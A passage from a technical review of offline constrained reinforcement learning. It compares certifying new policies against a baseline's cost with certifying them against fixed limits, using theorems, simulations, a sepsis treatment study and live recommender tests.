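For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, C* = 10 and an error of a tenth of the maximum total reward, the algorithm needs about a billion records in total, and any algorithm needs at least about 10 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The copying rule needed 2.5 billion records for every state-action pair whose probability changed. The comparison is rough because the two theorems guarantee different things, but it gives no reason to think that fixed limits always need more data.

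Chen and colleagues' assumptions are harder to meet. The analyst must know φ, and the logs must cover both a strictly safe policy and an optimal one. They also offer an adaptive version for when C* is unknown. Their main theorem assumes independent records. For a single long trajectory, the amount of data required grows with the square of the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long its past states continue to affect its current one.

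Later work extended guarantees under partial coverage to large state spaces. In *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, Hong and Tewari (2024) assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Without constraints, their algorithm needs on the order of (C*)²d³/((1 − γ)²ε²) records, regardless of the number of states. They also extend the algorithm to problems with constraints.

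Ko and colleagues allow general functions, such as neural networks. Writing J̄_c for the normalized cost and L̄ = (1 − γ)L for the normalized limit, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J̄_c(π̂) ≤ L̄ + ε_n, where ε_n is on the order of C* · √(ln(|W||Π||Q|/δ)/n).

W, Π and Q are the sets of weights, policies and value functions that the algorithm considers, and n is the number of independent records. The reward is also within ε_n of the best allowed. The theorem assumes:

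- Slater's condition with a known margin φ.
- An optimal policy in Π whose weights belong to W.
- A known ceiling C* on every weight in W.
- A set Q that contains the reward values of every policy in Π, and certain combinations of its reward and cost values.
- A ceiling of (2 + 1/φ)/(1 − γ) on every function in Q.

The logs no longer have to cover every policy, but the fourth assumption still requires the value functions in Q to represent every policy. Ko and colleagues show that their approach needs the sets to contain more than the optimal solution. They construct a problem in which the sets contain an optimal policy, its visits and the relevant optimal values, yet the equations also have a solution whose policy isn't optimal. An analyst can't confirm from the logs that Q is rich enough.

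Under the last assumption, a narrower margin can require many more records. For γ = 0.99, reducing φ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the upper bound on the values from 1,200 to 10,200. If the estimation error grows in proportion, the same accuracy requires about 72 times as many records.

| Theorem | Policies the logs must cover | Other main assumptions | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | All | Slater's condition, Bellman completeness | L plus errors |
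| Chen and colleagues | One optimal and one strictly safe | Known φ, finitely many states | L |
| Ko and colleagues | One optimal | Known φ and C*, values of all policies in Q | L plus an error |

Chemingui and colleagues take a middle position. Their method solves an ordinary offline learning problem for each value of λ it tries, and the error depends on how well the logs cover the best policy for that problem. At λ = 0, that policy ignores cost, so good coverage of a safe policy is not enough for their theorem if the search includes small values of λ.

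An analyst usually can't calculate C*, because the optimal policy is unknown. For problems without constraints, Ko and colleagues prove that their algorithm competes with any policy the logs cover, so guessing C* too low only lowers the standard of comparison. With constraints, their theorem requires a guess high enough to cover an optimal policy. Because C* is usually unknown and the constants are unspecified, the partial-coverage theorems show when learning is possible but don't give a bound for a particular dataset. The analyst would still need to test the learned policy against L on held-out data to certify it.

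A baseline that costs clearly less than L removes some of these difficulties. It is a strictly safe policy, its own logs cover it, and its average logged cost gives a lower bound on φ. The remaining assumptions, about the optimal policy and the value functions, are still needed.

### From a relative certificate to a fixed limit

The remark by Satija and colleagues about adding a certified difference to a bound on the baseline's own value provides a bridge to fixed limits that doesn't assume coverage of an optimal policy. For costs, let U_b be an upper bound on J_c(π_b) and U_Δ an upper bound on J_c(π) − J_c(π_b). If both hold, then

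J_c(π) ≤ U_b + U_Δ,

and the analyst can certify the new policy if the sum is at most L. For an overall δ of 0.05, each bound can fail with probability 0.025.

Consider 10,000 logs of the two-action example, where the baseline costs 0.190 and the new policy 0.185. If the averages equal their expected values, the normal approximation gives

U_b = 0.190 + 1.96 × 0.392/100 = 0.1977,

U_Δ = −0.005 + 1.96 × 0.055/100 = −0.0039.

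The sum is about 0.194. The direct 95% bound on the new policy's cost is 0.185 + 1.645 × 0.386/100, or about 0.191. The direct bound would be 0.193 even at the 97.5% confidence used for each part of the bridge, so the bridge does not give a tighter bound.

For bounds of this type, the bridge can't be tighter than the direct bound when both use a single set of logs. The weighted cost wC is the sum of C and (w − 1)C, so its standard deviation is at most the sum of their standard deviations. The bridge bounds these two parts separately, so it adds their margins and also needs a higher confidence level for each.

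With a million further records of the baseline's cost, like the hospital's outcome totals mentioned earlier, U_b falls to 0.1908 and the sum to about 0.187. The analyst can now certify a limit of 0.19, which was not possible with the direct bound. Reaching 0.187 with the direct bound would take about 118,000 full records instead of 10,000. The bridge needs only about 21,000 baseline costs to match the direct bound. If the million costs are independent of the 10,000 logs, combining the two standard errors into one lowers the bound slightly, to 0.186.

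The additional records must reflect the baseline's current performance. Suppose the baseline's cost was 0.185 when the million records were made and has since risen to 0.190. The bridge would then give about 0.182, below the new policy's true cost of 0.185. The relative certificate from the recent logs would still be valid.

If U_b is below L, the analyst can set ζ = L − U_b, and any relative certificate with that tolerance also certifies the limit. When L is well above U_b, this may require very little evidence about the new policy. In the example, the new policy moves 0.05 of probability from one action to the other, which can't raise a cost between 0 and 1 by more than 0.05. The baseline's 95% upper bound from 10,000 logs is 0.1965, so the new policy's cost is at most 0.2465 with the same confidence. This certifies a limit of 0.25 without estimating either action's cost.

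A looser relative theorem raises the lowest limit that the analyst can certify for the new policy. Suppose the baseline's cost is at most 30, and baseline bootstrapping guarantees only that the new policy costs at most 10 more than the baseline. Adding the two bounds shows that the new policy costs at most 40, so the analyst can certify it for limits of 40 and above. For a limit of 35, the analyst can certify only the baseline.

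If U_b is above L, the certified saving must be at least U_b − L. The new policy then has to differ substantially from the baseline, which makes the difference harder to estimate. For a limit of 0.15 in the two-action example, the new policy must take action 2 more than half the time. If it does so 60% of the time, its cost is 0.14, and the standard deviation is 0.55 for the difference and 0.61 for the cost itself. With 10,000 logs and a million further baseline costs, the bridge bound is 0.152 and the direct bound is 0.150. Knowing the baseline's cost precisely therefore helps most when the baseline meets the limit or exceeds it only slightly, and the new policy is close enough to the baseline for the logs to bound the difference tightly.

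## Simulated experiments where the true cost is known

Theorems for both constraints depend on constants and coverage conditions that an analyst usually can't check from logs. In a simulation, researchers know the environment, so they can calculate any policy's true cost or estimate it closely by running the policy many times. They can then repeatedly generate new logs, run the certification procedure on them, and count how often it returns a policy that violates the constraint. The count applies only to the simulated problems, but it doesn't depend on any bound being correct.

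### A grid world with pits

Satija and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in one corner and tries to reach the opposite corner within 200 steps. Each move succeeds with a probability drawn at random for that cell and direction, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3. The agent earns 1,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1 on every other step, and each step in a pit adds 1 to a separate cost. The fixed limit on this cost is 2, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

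The experiments used 100 such problems, and the best policy within the limit was calculated for each. The baseline mixed that policy with uniformly random moves, with the best policy making up 10%, 40%, 70% or 90% of the mix. The logs held 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories, and δ was 0.1. With three choices of weights on the two objectives, each average covers 1,200 runs. A run failed if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either objective, by taking longer to reach the goal or by spending more steps in pits.

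| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Maximize the weighted sum of the objectives | High with any amount of data |
| Add advantage constraints from the estimated model | High with few trajectories, lower with more |
| Also limit the deviation from the baseline (multi-objective SPIBB) | Below 10% with any amount of data |
| Held-out test with Student's t | Below 10% with any amount of data |
| Le and colleagues' method for fixed limits | High, especially with few trajectories |

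The second and third methods differ only in the limit on deviation, so that limit accounts for the lower failure rate with few trajectories. Loosening it from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1 made failures more common. As the logs grew, both certified methods improved more on the baseline.

With settings tuned for each combination of baseline and weights, SPIBB improved on the baseline by more than the held-out test did with the same logs, and still failed less than 10% of the time. However, Satija and colleagues tuned both methods by trying the settings on one random problem, discarding those that broke the constraint there, and keeping the one with the largest true improvement. An analyst with only logs would need a realistic simulator to do this.

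The averages also don't measure how often each method fails on a particular problem, because each problem contributed only one set of logs per setting. An average failure rate below 10% could therefore include some problems on which a method would fail half the time. This matters less under the Bayesian interpretation of δ, which allows failures to be averaged over plausible environments.

In one problem that Satija and colleagues examined closely, the method with advantage constraints alone failed more often when the baseline was better. A better baseline leaves less room for improvement under the relative constraint. Under a fixed limit, a baseline with a lower cost makes certification easier, because the costs of policies close to it are further below the limit.

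### Judging a fixed-limit method against the baseline

Le and colleagues designed their method to meet a fixed limit, but in this experiment a policy fails if it does worse than the baseline. A policy can therefore fail with a pit cost below 2, or meet the cost requirement with a pit cost far above 2.

Some of the baselines probably exceeded the limit. A policy that moved at random and never reached the goal would spend about 30% of its steps in pits, for a discounted cost of about 26 over 200 steps, so the baselines that moved randomly 90% of the time were likely far above the limit. When the baseline is over the limit, any policy with a higher pit cost than the baseline breaks both constraints, so judging by the baseline does not overcount cost failures. But a policy can also fail by reaching the goal more slowly than the baseline, which a fixed limit on pit steps allows.

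The settings may also have disadvantaged the method. Satija and colleagues capped its penalty at 10 per pit step. If they left the rewards unscaled, reaching the goal two steps later lowers the return by 12 to 18 for routes of up to 60 steps, so the penalized objective favors crossing a pit over taking two extra steps to avoid it. A cap this low could prevent the method from enforcing a limit of 2 even with perfect estimates. The low cap probably doesn't explain the failures with few trajectories, because Satija and colleagues also tried caps of 50 and 100 and found no combination of settings that kept the failure rate low with little data.

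When data are scarce, this fixed-limit method therefore doesn't reliably produce policies that perform at least as well as the baseline, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would have kept the pit cost below 2.

### Adding more objectives

Satija and colleagues also added more kinds of pit, each with its own cost, and tested the two certified methods on 10 random problems. With up to 17 objectives (one reward and 16 costs), SPIBB could still improve on the baseline with a failure rate below 10% for some value of ε. With more objectives, both methods became very conservative, and the best choice was to return the baseline.

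A likely cause of this is that few policy changes are good for every objective. The error bounds grow too slowly with the number of objectives to be the explanation. In a state with four actions, the policy can change in three independent directions, and each advantage constraint rules out half of all possible changes. If those halves were random, a standard result in geometry implies that some change would always satisfy two constraints. With five constraints, such a change would exist in 69% of states, and with 17, in only 0.2%. The real constraints aren't random because reaching the goal sooner tends to reduce every kind of pit cost, so the true shares are probably higher.

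A positive tolerance for each objective would permit more changes. Fixed limits would too, if the baseline is clearly below all of them. If the baseline exceeds several limits, the new policy has to reduce all of those costs at once, which may be harder than matching the baseline.

### Insulin doses in a simulated patient

The diabetes experiment from the 2019 Seldonian paper also tests the relative constraint, with ζ = 0. *AI Safety*, the UMass project's page on the paper, describes this as a requirement that a change to the insulin controller not make low blood sugar more frequent.

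To require that cost be no worse than the baseline, a medical researcher only has to recognize low blood sugar in past records, for example by marking the days on which it occurred. A fixed limit would also require them to choose an acceptable frequency, which might be impossible to reach for some patients and too lenient for others.

A detailed metabolic simulator generated the records, so Thomas and colleagues could check each proposed policy. The certified procedure never failed in the 200 trials mentioned earlier, so if the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. Some trials were safe because the procedure kept the initial policy, whereas the conventional method always changed it.

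The published paper also includes an experiment with a fixed limit, but on a different problem with real data. According to UMass, three conventional algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams, and their average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 grade points. Two Seldonian algorithms had to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Both did so and never returned "no solution found".

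This fixed limit was much easier to test than a limit on a new policy's cost. The records contain each student's actual grades, so an analyst can calculate any prediction rule's error on every record without needing importance weights or worrying about coverage. The two experiments therefore don't show which constraint is harder to certify for a new policy.

### When the behavior policy breaks the limit

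Wei and colleagues proved a baseline-relative theorem for Weighted Safe Actor-Critic, but in their experiments mostly judged its policies against a fixed limit. Their smaller experiment had finitely many states and a cost limit of 0.1. The behavior policies mixed the optimal policy with a random one in various proportions, and some exceeded the limit. They report that their method found a safe, improved policy in every case, including these. This result goes beyond their theorem, which guarantees only that the new policy is about as safe as the reference policy.

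They also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Over 10 repetitions, the full method averaged a cost of 0.014 and a reward of 0.788. Without the term that makes the critics roughly satisfy the Bellman equation, the cost rose to 0.323, more than three times the limit, and the reward fell to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty on excess cost left both averages unchanged, although Wei and colleagues credit that penalty with raising the reward.

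The larger experiments used neural networks and four robot-control tasks. In two tasks, a ball or a car has to circle quickly without leaving a safe zone. In the other two, a robot has to press the right button or push a box to a goal while avoiding hazards. The next table compares the method with behavior cloning, which imitates the logs, so it stands in for the behavior policy. Costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds it.

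| Task | Cost of imitation | Cost of Weighted Safe Actor-Critic | Reward of imitation | Reward of Weighted Safe Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| CarCircle | 1.43 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| PointButton | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| PointPush | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Imitation exceeded the cost limit in CarCircle and PointButton, while the new method stayed within it in all four tasks and had a lower cost than imitation in each. However, the new method earned only about half as much reward as imitation in the last two tasks, so it didn't match the behavior policy on both reward and cost. The theorem guarantees such a match, up to its error terms.

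BallCircle may belong with the tasks in which the behavior policy broke the limit. In a second comparison, Wei and colleagues averaged results over limits of 10, 20 and 40, using published results for the other methods. Imitation had an average normalized cost of 4.71 there, which implies an actual cost of about 81, while the 0.95 in the table implies 38. The two costs should be similar because imitation ignores the limit, and Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

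These experiments also don't test the theorem's bound, because the practical algorithm differs from the one in the proof. It keeps the penalty λ between 1 and 20. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 20, the last term of the bound is 100/20 = 5, which is more than the largest possible difference between normalized costs, 2. The algorithm also adds a task-specific constant to the estimated cost, which makes it more cautious. This could explain part of its low cost, as well as its low reward in the last two tasks.

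### How often fixed-limit methods meet the limit

The results that Wei and colleagues borrowed come from a widely used benchmark, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits and combined the trajectories, so the logs have no single baseline policy. The closest substitute is behavior cloning on all the logs.

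They report results for 23 representative tasks, each averaged over three limits and three random seeds. The next table shows, for each method, how many tasks had an average cost within the limit and how many had an average cost no higher than that of imitating all the logs.

| Method | How it learns | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with no higher cost than imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Imitates all the logs | 6 of 23 | (the comparison) |
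| BC-Safe | Imitates only trajectories within the limit | 19 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target reward and cost | 13 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| CPQ | Estimates future rewards and costs, and penalizes violations | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| BEAR-Lag | Estimates future rewards and costs, and adjusts λ | 7 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| BCQ-Lag | Estimates future rewards and costs, and adjusts λ | 7 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
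| COptiDICE | Reweights the logged states and actions | 7 of 23 | 9 of 23 |

The six methods designed to meet the limit did so in 64 of 138 cases, or 46%. Their cost was no higher than that of imitation in 74 cases, or 54%. None of these policies was certified, so the percentages don't show which constraint is easier to certify. But policies often met one constraint without meeting the other. For example, BCQ-Lag met the limit but had a higher cost than imitation in five tasks.

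A policy trained to imitate all the logs exceeded the cost limit in 17 of the 23 tasks. In those tasks, a new policy could be certified as no worse than imitation and still exceed the limit. The proportion is this high partly because Liu and colleagues deliberately included high-cost trajectories in the benchmark, so it isn't an estimate of how often real baselines exceed their limits.

The simplest method, BC-Safe, met the limit most often but usually earned less reward. On the 15 tasks from the SafetyGymnasium simulator, its average normalized reward was 0.27, compared with 0.48 for CDT. CDT exceeded the limit in 10 of the 23 tasks, although Liu and colleagues describe it as generally earning higher rewards while staying safe.

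Liu and colleagues attribute many violations to errors in estimating future costs. If a method underestimates the cost, it applies almost no penalty and the policy takes too many risks. If it overestimates the cost, the policy becomes too cautious. CPQ did both. Its cost was more than nine times the limit in one button-pressing task, but in the driving tasks it had almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Most methods' costs fell when they had more data.

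The averages also hide some violations. Suppose a policy ignores the limit and always costs 30, and the three limits are 20, 40 and 80. Its costs relative to the limits are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so the benchmark classifies it as safe even though it exceeds the lowest limit. Averaging over random seeds can also hide a failed training run. An average below 1 is therefore much weaker than a 95% guarantee for each limit.

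None of the methods in this table returns a finite-sample certificate for its policy. Liu and colleagues list certification as an open problem, and Wei and colleagues say that neural-network methods in this area perform well but lack theoretical guarantees. Neither Chemingui and colleagues nor *Certified Safety Curation*, the newer work described earlier, provides a usable certificate for the learned policy.

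### Testing both constraints on the same logs

None of these experiments tests certificates for both constraints on the same logs with the same estimator. The grid world would suit this test because it has a known baseline, a fixed limit and calculable true costs.

A researcher would draw many sets of logs from one baseline and use each set to test the same candidate policies against both constraints. They would first set ζ to zero and L to the baseline's known true cost. Both constraints then accept the same policies, so any difference in the results comes from the estimation. The researcher would then raise and lower L to see how much slack the fixed limit needs to compensate for its noisier estimate. For each constraint, they would count how often the procedure certifies a bad policy and how often it certifies a good one that differs from the baseline.

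For the two-action example with 4,000 logs, the normal approximation predicts that the paired relative test would certify the new policy almost every time. The test against a fixed limit of 0.19, the baseline's true cost, would certify it only about 20% of the time. With a limit of 0.25, the fixed-limit test would also certify it almost every time. The gap between the two tests at 0.19 may be smaller in problems with many steps, where pairing removes less of the noise.

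## Results from hospital records and a live recommender test

A hospital has to estimate a new treatment policy's cost from records, under assumptions that the records can't confirm, whereas a video platform can measure a new policy's effect directly by testing it on live users. The best-documented real examples of these two situations are a study of sepsis treatment and a pair of recommender tests.

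### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows an abnormal response to infection. Doctors treat it with repeated doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses for each patient are hard to determine. Satija and colleagues applied their multi-objective methods to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. They described each patient's condition in every four-hour period with 48 clinical variables and grouped these descriptions into 750 clusters, which serve as the states. The 25 actions are the combinations of five dose levels for each treatment.

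The reward, given at the end of the stay, is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The cost is 10 for each rare treatment, meaning an action that appears fewer than 10 times for that state in the training records. With γ = 0.99, the clinicians' survival value is 64.78 and their rare-treatment cost is 13.58.

The next table gives the estimated survival value of each new policy, followed by its rare-treatment cost. The unconstrained method maximizes a weighted sum of the two objectives, and the other two methods also require the policy to match the clinicians on both.

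| Weights on survival and rare treatments | Unconstrained | Multi-objective SPIBB | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 97.68 / 27.64 | 66.11 / 13.42 | 65.95 / 13.37 |
| 1 and 1 | 87.17 / 2.41 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.37 / 2.58 |
| 0 and 1 | 58.27 / 0.04 | 76.07 / 0.07 | 76.54 / 0.09 |

When all the weight is on survival, the unconstrained policy has twice the clinicians' rare-treatment cost, and when all the weight is on rare treatments, its survival value falls below theirs. The constrained policies do at least as well as the clinicians on both objectives in every row. In the middle row, however, the unconstrained policy also meets both constraints and does slightly better than SPIBB, so the constraints brought no benefit there. Satija and colleagues describe such well-chosen weights as rare.

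The policies also differ in how often they depart from common practice on vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often give none. The unconstrained policy trained only on survival recommends vasopressors in 562 of those states (78%), including large doses in 295. The SPIBB policy with equal weights recommends them in 93 of those states (13%), and the one with weight only on rare treatments does so in 134 (19%).

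This comparison changes two things, because the first policy has neither the constraints nor any weight on rare treatments. It would be fairer to compare the policy with 93 states to the unconstrained policy with equal weights, but Satija and colleagues don't give the latter's vasopressor count. The percentages are also shares of states, some of which are much more common than others, so they don't measure the share of patients affected.

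### Estimated values and missing certificates

Satija and colleagues estimated the new policies' survival values, rather than observing them, with a doubly robust estimator. It predicts a policy's value with a fitted model and corrects the model's errors with importance weights. The results are averaged over 10 random splits of the patients. Satija and colleagues warn against treating the policies as ready for use in intensive care.

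A rough calculation supports the warning. In the records, 86% of patients survived. The average reward would be 72.4 without discounting, and discounting reduces it by about a tenth, to 64.78. If every patient survived and stays were just as long, the value would be about 89. The unconstrained policy's estimate of 97.68 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care within about half a day, but survivors in the records stayed an average of 57 hours. Even the constrained policy's estimate of 86.77 implies that only about 1.5% of patients would die, compared with 14% under the clinicians. An improvement this large is more likely to reflect errors in the estimate than better dosing.

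The SPIBB results also carry no useful certificate. Satija and colleagues tuned only ε, the limit on deviation from the baseline, and set δ to 1, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ = 0. This is easy to correct because δ enters the error bounds only through a logarithm. Increasing ε by at most about 13% would be enough for the same policies to obey the deviation limit at δ = 0.05.

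The tolerance is a bigger problem. The policy in the first row used ε = 0.01, for which the theorem's tolerance is V_max, or 100 here. A survival value of 64.78 − 100 = −35, or a survival rate of about 30%, would therefore satisfy the guarantee. The SPIBB results in the other two rows match those for ε = 10, where the tolerance is 1,000 times V_max. At that setting, removing the deviation limit barely changed the estimates.

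The held-out test comes closer to a certificate because Satija and colleagues ran it with δ as low as 0.1. For the first row it probably returned the baseline, since 65.95 is also the value they give elsewhere for the clinicians on the test set. For the other two rows it returned a new policy. Its results all have zero standard deviation across the 10 splits, which suggests they come from a single split. The test also used the clinicians' average as its threshold, without a margin for error. When Satija and colleagues raised δ to 0.9 and switched to a weighted version of the estimator, the test passed a policy with a rare-treatment cost of 15.41.

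### Counting rare treatments as harm

The cost in this study depends on how often clinicians gave a treatment in a given state, regardless of whether it helped or harmed patients. Treatments they gave often have zero cost, and those they seldom tried have the full cost of 10. Being "no worse than the clinicians" on this cost therefore partly means acting like them. A fixed limit on the same cost would have the same defect. Most of the protection for patients has to come from the constraint on survival, which is a real outcome.

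Defining cost by rarity gives an action that never appears in the logs the maximum immediate cost, so the estimate can't make it look harmless. Satija and colleagues also argue against deleting rare treatments from the data. When they removed every state-action pair with fewer than 100 records, the survival value of the policy trained only on survival fell to 11.26. Keeping those records and treating rarity as a cost gave 86.75.

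Other work on sepsis also relies on similarity to clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the same database and number of actions. The researchers can't test on live patients, so their measures include how often the policy chooses the clinician's action. Ren and Liao (2026) object in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that standard measures reward imitation and can miss harmful patterns that a policy has copied. Their example is withdrawing treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. It would be dangerous for a policy to copy this pattern for patients who could recover, but a cost based on rarity would not penalize it if withdrawal were common in those states.

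### What the clinicians saw

Hospital records may omit information that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This problem, called hidden confounding, biases estimates no matter how many records there are. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records don't show how ill they look, the drug will appear more harmful than it is. The drug will appear to help everyone if doctors give it only to patients who will benefit.

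Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe an observational study which suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomized clinical trial, the investigators had to stop the hormone arm early because heart disease was more common in that arm.

Sepsis records have similar gaps. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that emergency patients often have no previous record at the hospital, so other illnesses may be missing from the data. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics, and also affects the patient's chance of survival. Clinicians also act on observations and conversations that nobody records.

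An analyst can bound the resulting error by assuming that hidden information has limited influence on treatment. In the marginal sensitivity model, the odds of receiving a treatment, given everything the clinician knew, differ by at most a factor of Γ from the odds given the records alone. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The analyst can't estimate Γ from the data, but can leave out a recorded variable, such as age, see how much the estimated odds change, and ask whether an unrecorded variable could change them as much.

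### Relative and fixed-limit claims under confounding

Suppose the two-action example comes from a hospital. Clinicians choose action 1 for 90% of patients and action 2 for 10%, and the logged rates of harm are 0.2 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2. The new policy uses only the recorded information and chooses action 2 for 15% of patients. For harms this rare, Γ = 2 implies that patients who didn't receive an action would have been harmed by it at between half and twice the rate logged for those who did. The next table shows the resulting ranges, ignoring sampling error.

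| Quantity | Estimate if Γ = 1 | Range if Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the new policy | 0.185 | 0.170 to 0.216 |
| Cost of the new policy minus the cost of a rule that chooses action 2 at random for 10% of patients | −0.005 | −0.008 to 0 |
| Cost of the new policy minus the clinicians' actual cost | −0.005 | −0.020 to 0.026 |

The second row compares the new policy with a rule that copies how often the clinicians chose each action but not their judgment. Both policies use only recorded information, so most of the uncertainty cancels, and the range is less than a fifth the width of the range for the new policy's cost. The analyst can still conclude that the new policy is no worse.

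Nothing cancels in the third row, because the clinicians' cost is the logged average of 0.190 with or without hidden confounding. In the worst case, the clinicians gave action 2 to the patients it helped most. Those patients had a harm rate of 0.1 but would have had 0.4 under action 1. The other patients would have had a rate of 0.2 under either action. A policy that can't recognize the first group loses this benefit, and the new policy then costs 0.026 more than the clinicians.

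Even a policy that exactly copies the clinicians' recorded frequencies could have a cost as high as 0.217. The usual estimate would give it the clinicians' own cost of 0.190, because its importance weights are all 1. Similarly, in the sepsis study, SPIBB with ε = 0 copies the estimated clinician policy and has the same estimated survival value as the clinicians, 64.78. The baseline in a relative guarantee therefore needs to be defined as either the clinicians themselves or a rule fitted to their records.

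In the example, the new policy's cost is at most 0.216, so the analyst can still certify that it is below a loose fixed limit of 0.25. The analyst cannot certify that it is below 0.20 or that it is no worse than the clinicians' cost.

Kallus and Zhou developed a learning method for the relative claim. Over all weights that Γ permits, it minimizes how much worse the new policy could be than a chosen baseline, such as "never treat" or a written guideline. If the search includes the baseline itself, this worst-case difference is never above zero, because the baseline is no worse than itself. They prove that, with high probability, the true difference is then at most an error term that shrinks as the data grow. The proof requires Γ to be large enough and every treatment to have some minimum probability given the hidden information. This guarantee protects patients against a policy worse than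 the chosen baseline, but if clinicians already do better than that baseline, the new policy could still be worse than their current care.

The choice of baseline affects which policy comes out best only when there is confounding, because the worst case for the difference then depends on both policies. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare the two criteria in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. A planner optimizing the worst-case outcome compares the worst case for treatment with the worst case for no treatment. Optimizing the worst-case improvement over never treating is more conservative, because the planner then treats only when the worst case for treatment is better than the best case for no treatment.

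If the baseline always takes action 1 in the two-action example, then for Γ between 2 and about 2.4, minimizing the worst-case cost selects action 2 for everyone, while minimizing the worst-case difference from the baseline keeps action 1. Jin and colleagues' criteria rank policies rather than certify them, but the same ranges determine which certificates are possible.

According to Jin and colleagues, Kallus and Zhou's original method also overstates the worst case. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive the tightest possible bounds on a policy's value under the same assumption and extend them to improvement over a baseline such as the standard of care. Tighter bounds remove unnecessary caution but not the uncertainty that Γ represents.

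These results concern single decisions. When hidden information affects every decision in a sequence, Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if each decision's weight could be wrong by 10%, the weight of a hospital stay with 14 decisions could be wrong by a factor of 3.8. They obtain useful bounds when only one decision is confounded, as when doctors choose the first antibiotics using unrecorded information but then follow standard protocols.

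Additional data can sometimes make a fixed-limit claim possible too. In ride-hailing, Shi and colleagues use the final discount on each ride, which carries the whole effect of the platform's decision but doesn't depend directly on the hidden factors. This intermediate variable lets them construct a valid confidence interval for a policy's own value. Hospitals may not have a suitable variable. *Medical world models* (2026) concludes that policies learned from clinical data need prospective validation, which means testing them on new patients under controlled conditions.

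### Two live tests on a video platform

Jeunen and Ustimenko tested their recommenders on a short-video platform with more than 160 million monthly users. The recommender ranks videos by combining several goals, and a policy sets the weight on each goal. They trained one policy to maximize a lower bound on its own value and another to maximize a lower bound on its improvement over the production policy, using the paired estimator. Each policy then ran against production for 14 days. The next table gives 95% intervals for the change from production, corrected for testing several metrics.

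| Metric | Trained on value, 6.4 million users | Trained on improvement, 14.8 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | −0.04% to +0.06% |
| Engaging users | −0.12% to +0.12% | +0.00% to +0.19% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.14% to +0.32% |

Both policies were trained to raise the learned reward, and both did. Jeunen and Ustimenko point out that the policy trained on improvement had the larger estimated effect and also increased the number of engaging users.

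The results don't settle which training objective is better. For the learned reward, the midpoints of the two intervals differ by 0.075 percentage points. If the tests were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.07 to +0.22 points. This range includes zero, though the first policy could still be slightly better. The overlap of the two intervals in the table wouldn't be enough to show that the comparison is inconclusive.

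The second test also had 2.3 times as many users. With only 6.4 million users, its intervals would have been about 1.5 times as wide, and the interval for engaging users would have run from about −0.05% to +0.24%. The larger sample may therefore explain the additional significant metric. A direct comparison would assign users at random to the two policies during the same two weeks.

Both tests measured rewards, and neither policy had a cost constraint to meet. But if the platform treated lost retention as a cost, the retention results could serve as an example of a live relative certificate. The first test would support "no worse than production" with a tolerance of 0.05% and the second with 0.04%, but neither would support it with ζ = 0. These bounds come from the live users, not from the logs. Jeunen and Ustimenko don't report the lower bounds they calculated from the logs before the tests,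 so readers can't check whether those bounds held.

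## What the baseline gives as a fallback, and what it costs

When the logs don't support a certificate for any new policy, a hospital normally keeps treating patients as before. Doing so satisfies the baseline-relative constraint but may not satisfy a fixed limit.

### What the fallback provides

The baseline is never worse than itself, so a procedure for the relative constraint always has a policy to return, even without data. With ζ = 0, nobody has to choose a limit either. Satija and colleagues add that users can try different weights on their objectives without much risk, because except with the failure probability, a poor choice of weights can't produce a policy that does worse than the baseline on any objective by more than the tolerance.

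The baseline has also been in use, so its cost is on record and the staff who ran it have had time to notice harms that the cost doesn't count. A new policy's certificate covers only the cost the analyst defined. If that cost counts low blood sugar but not missed injections, a new insulin policy can pass the test and still be so complicated that patients skip doses.

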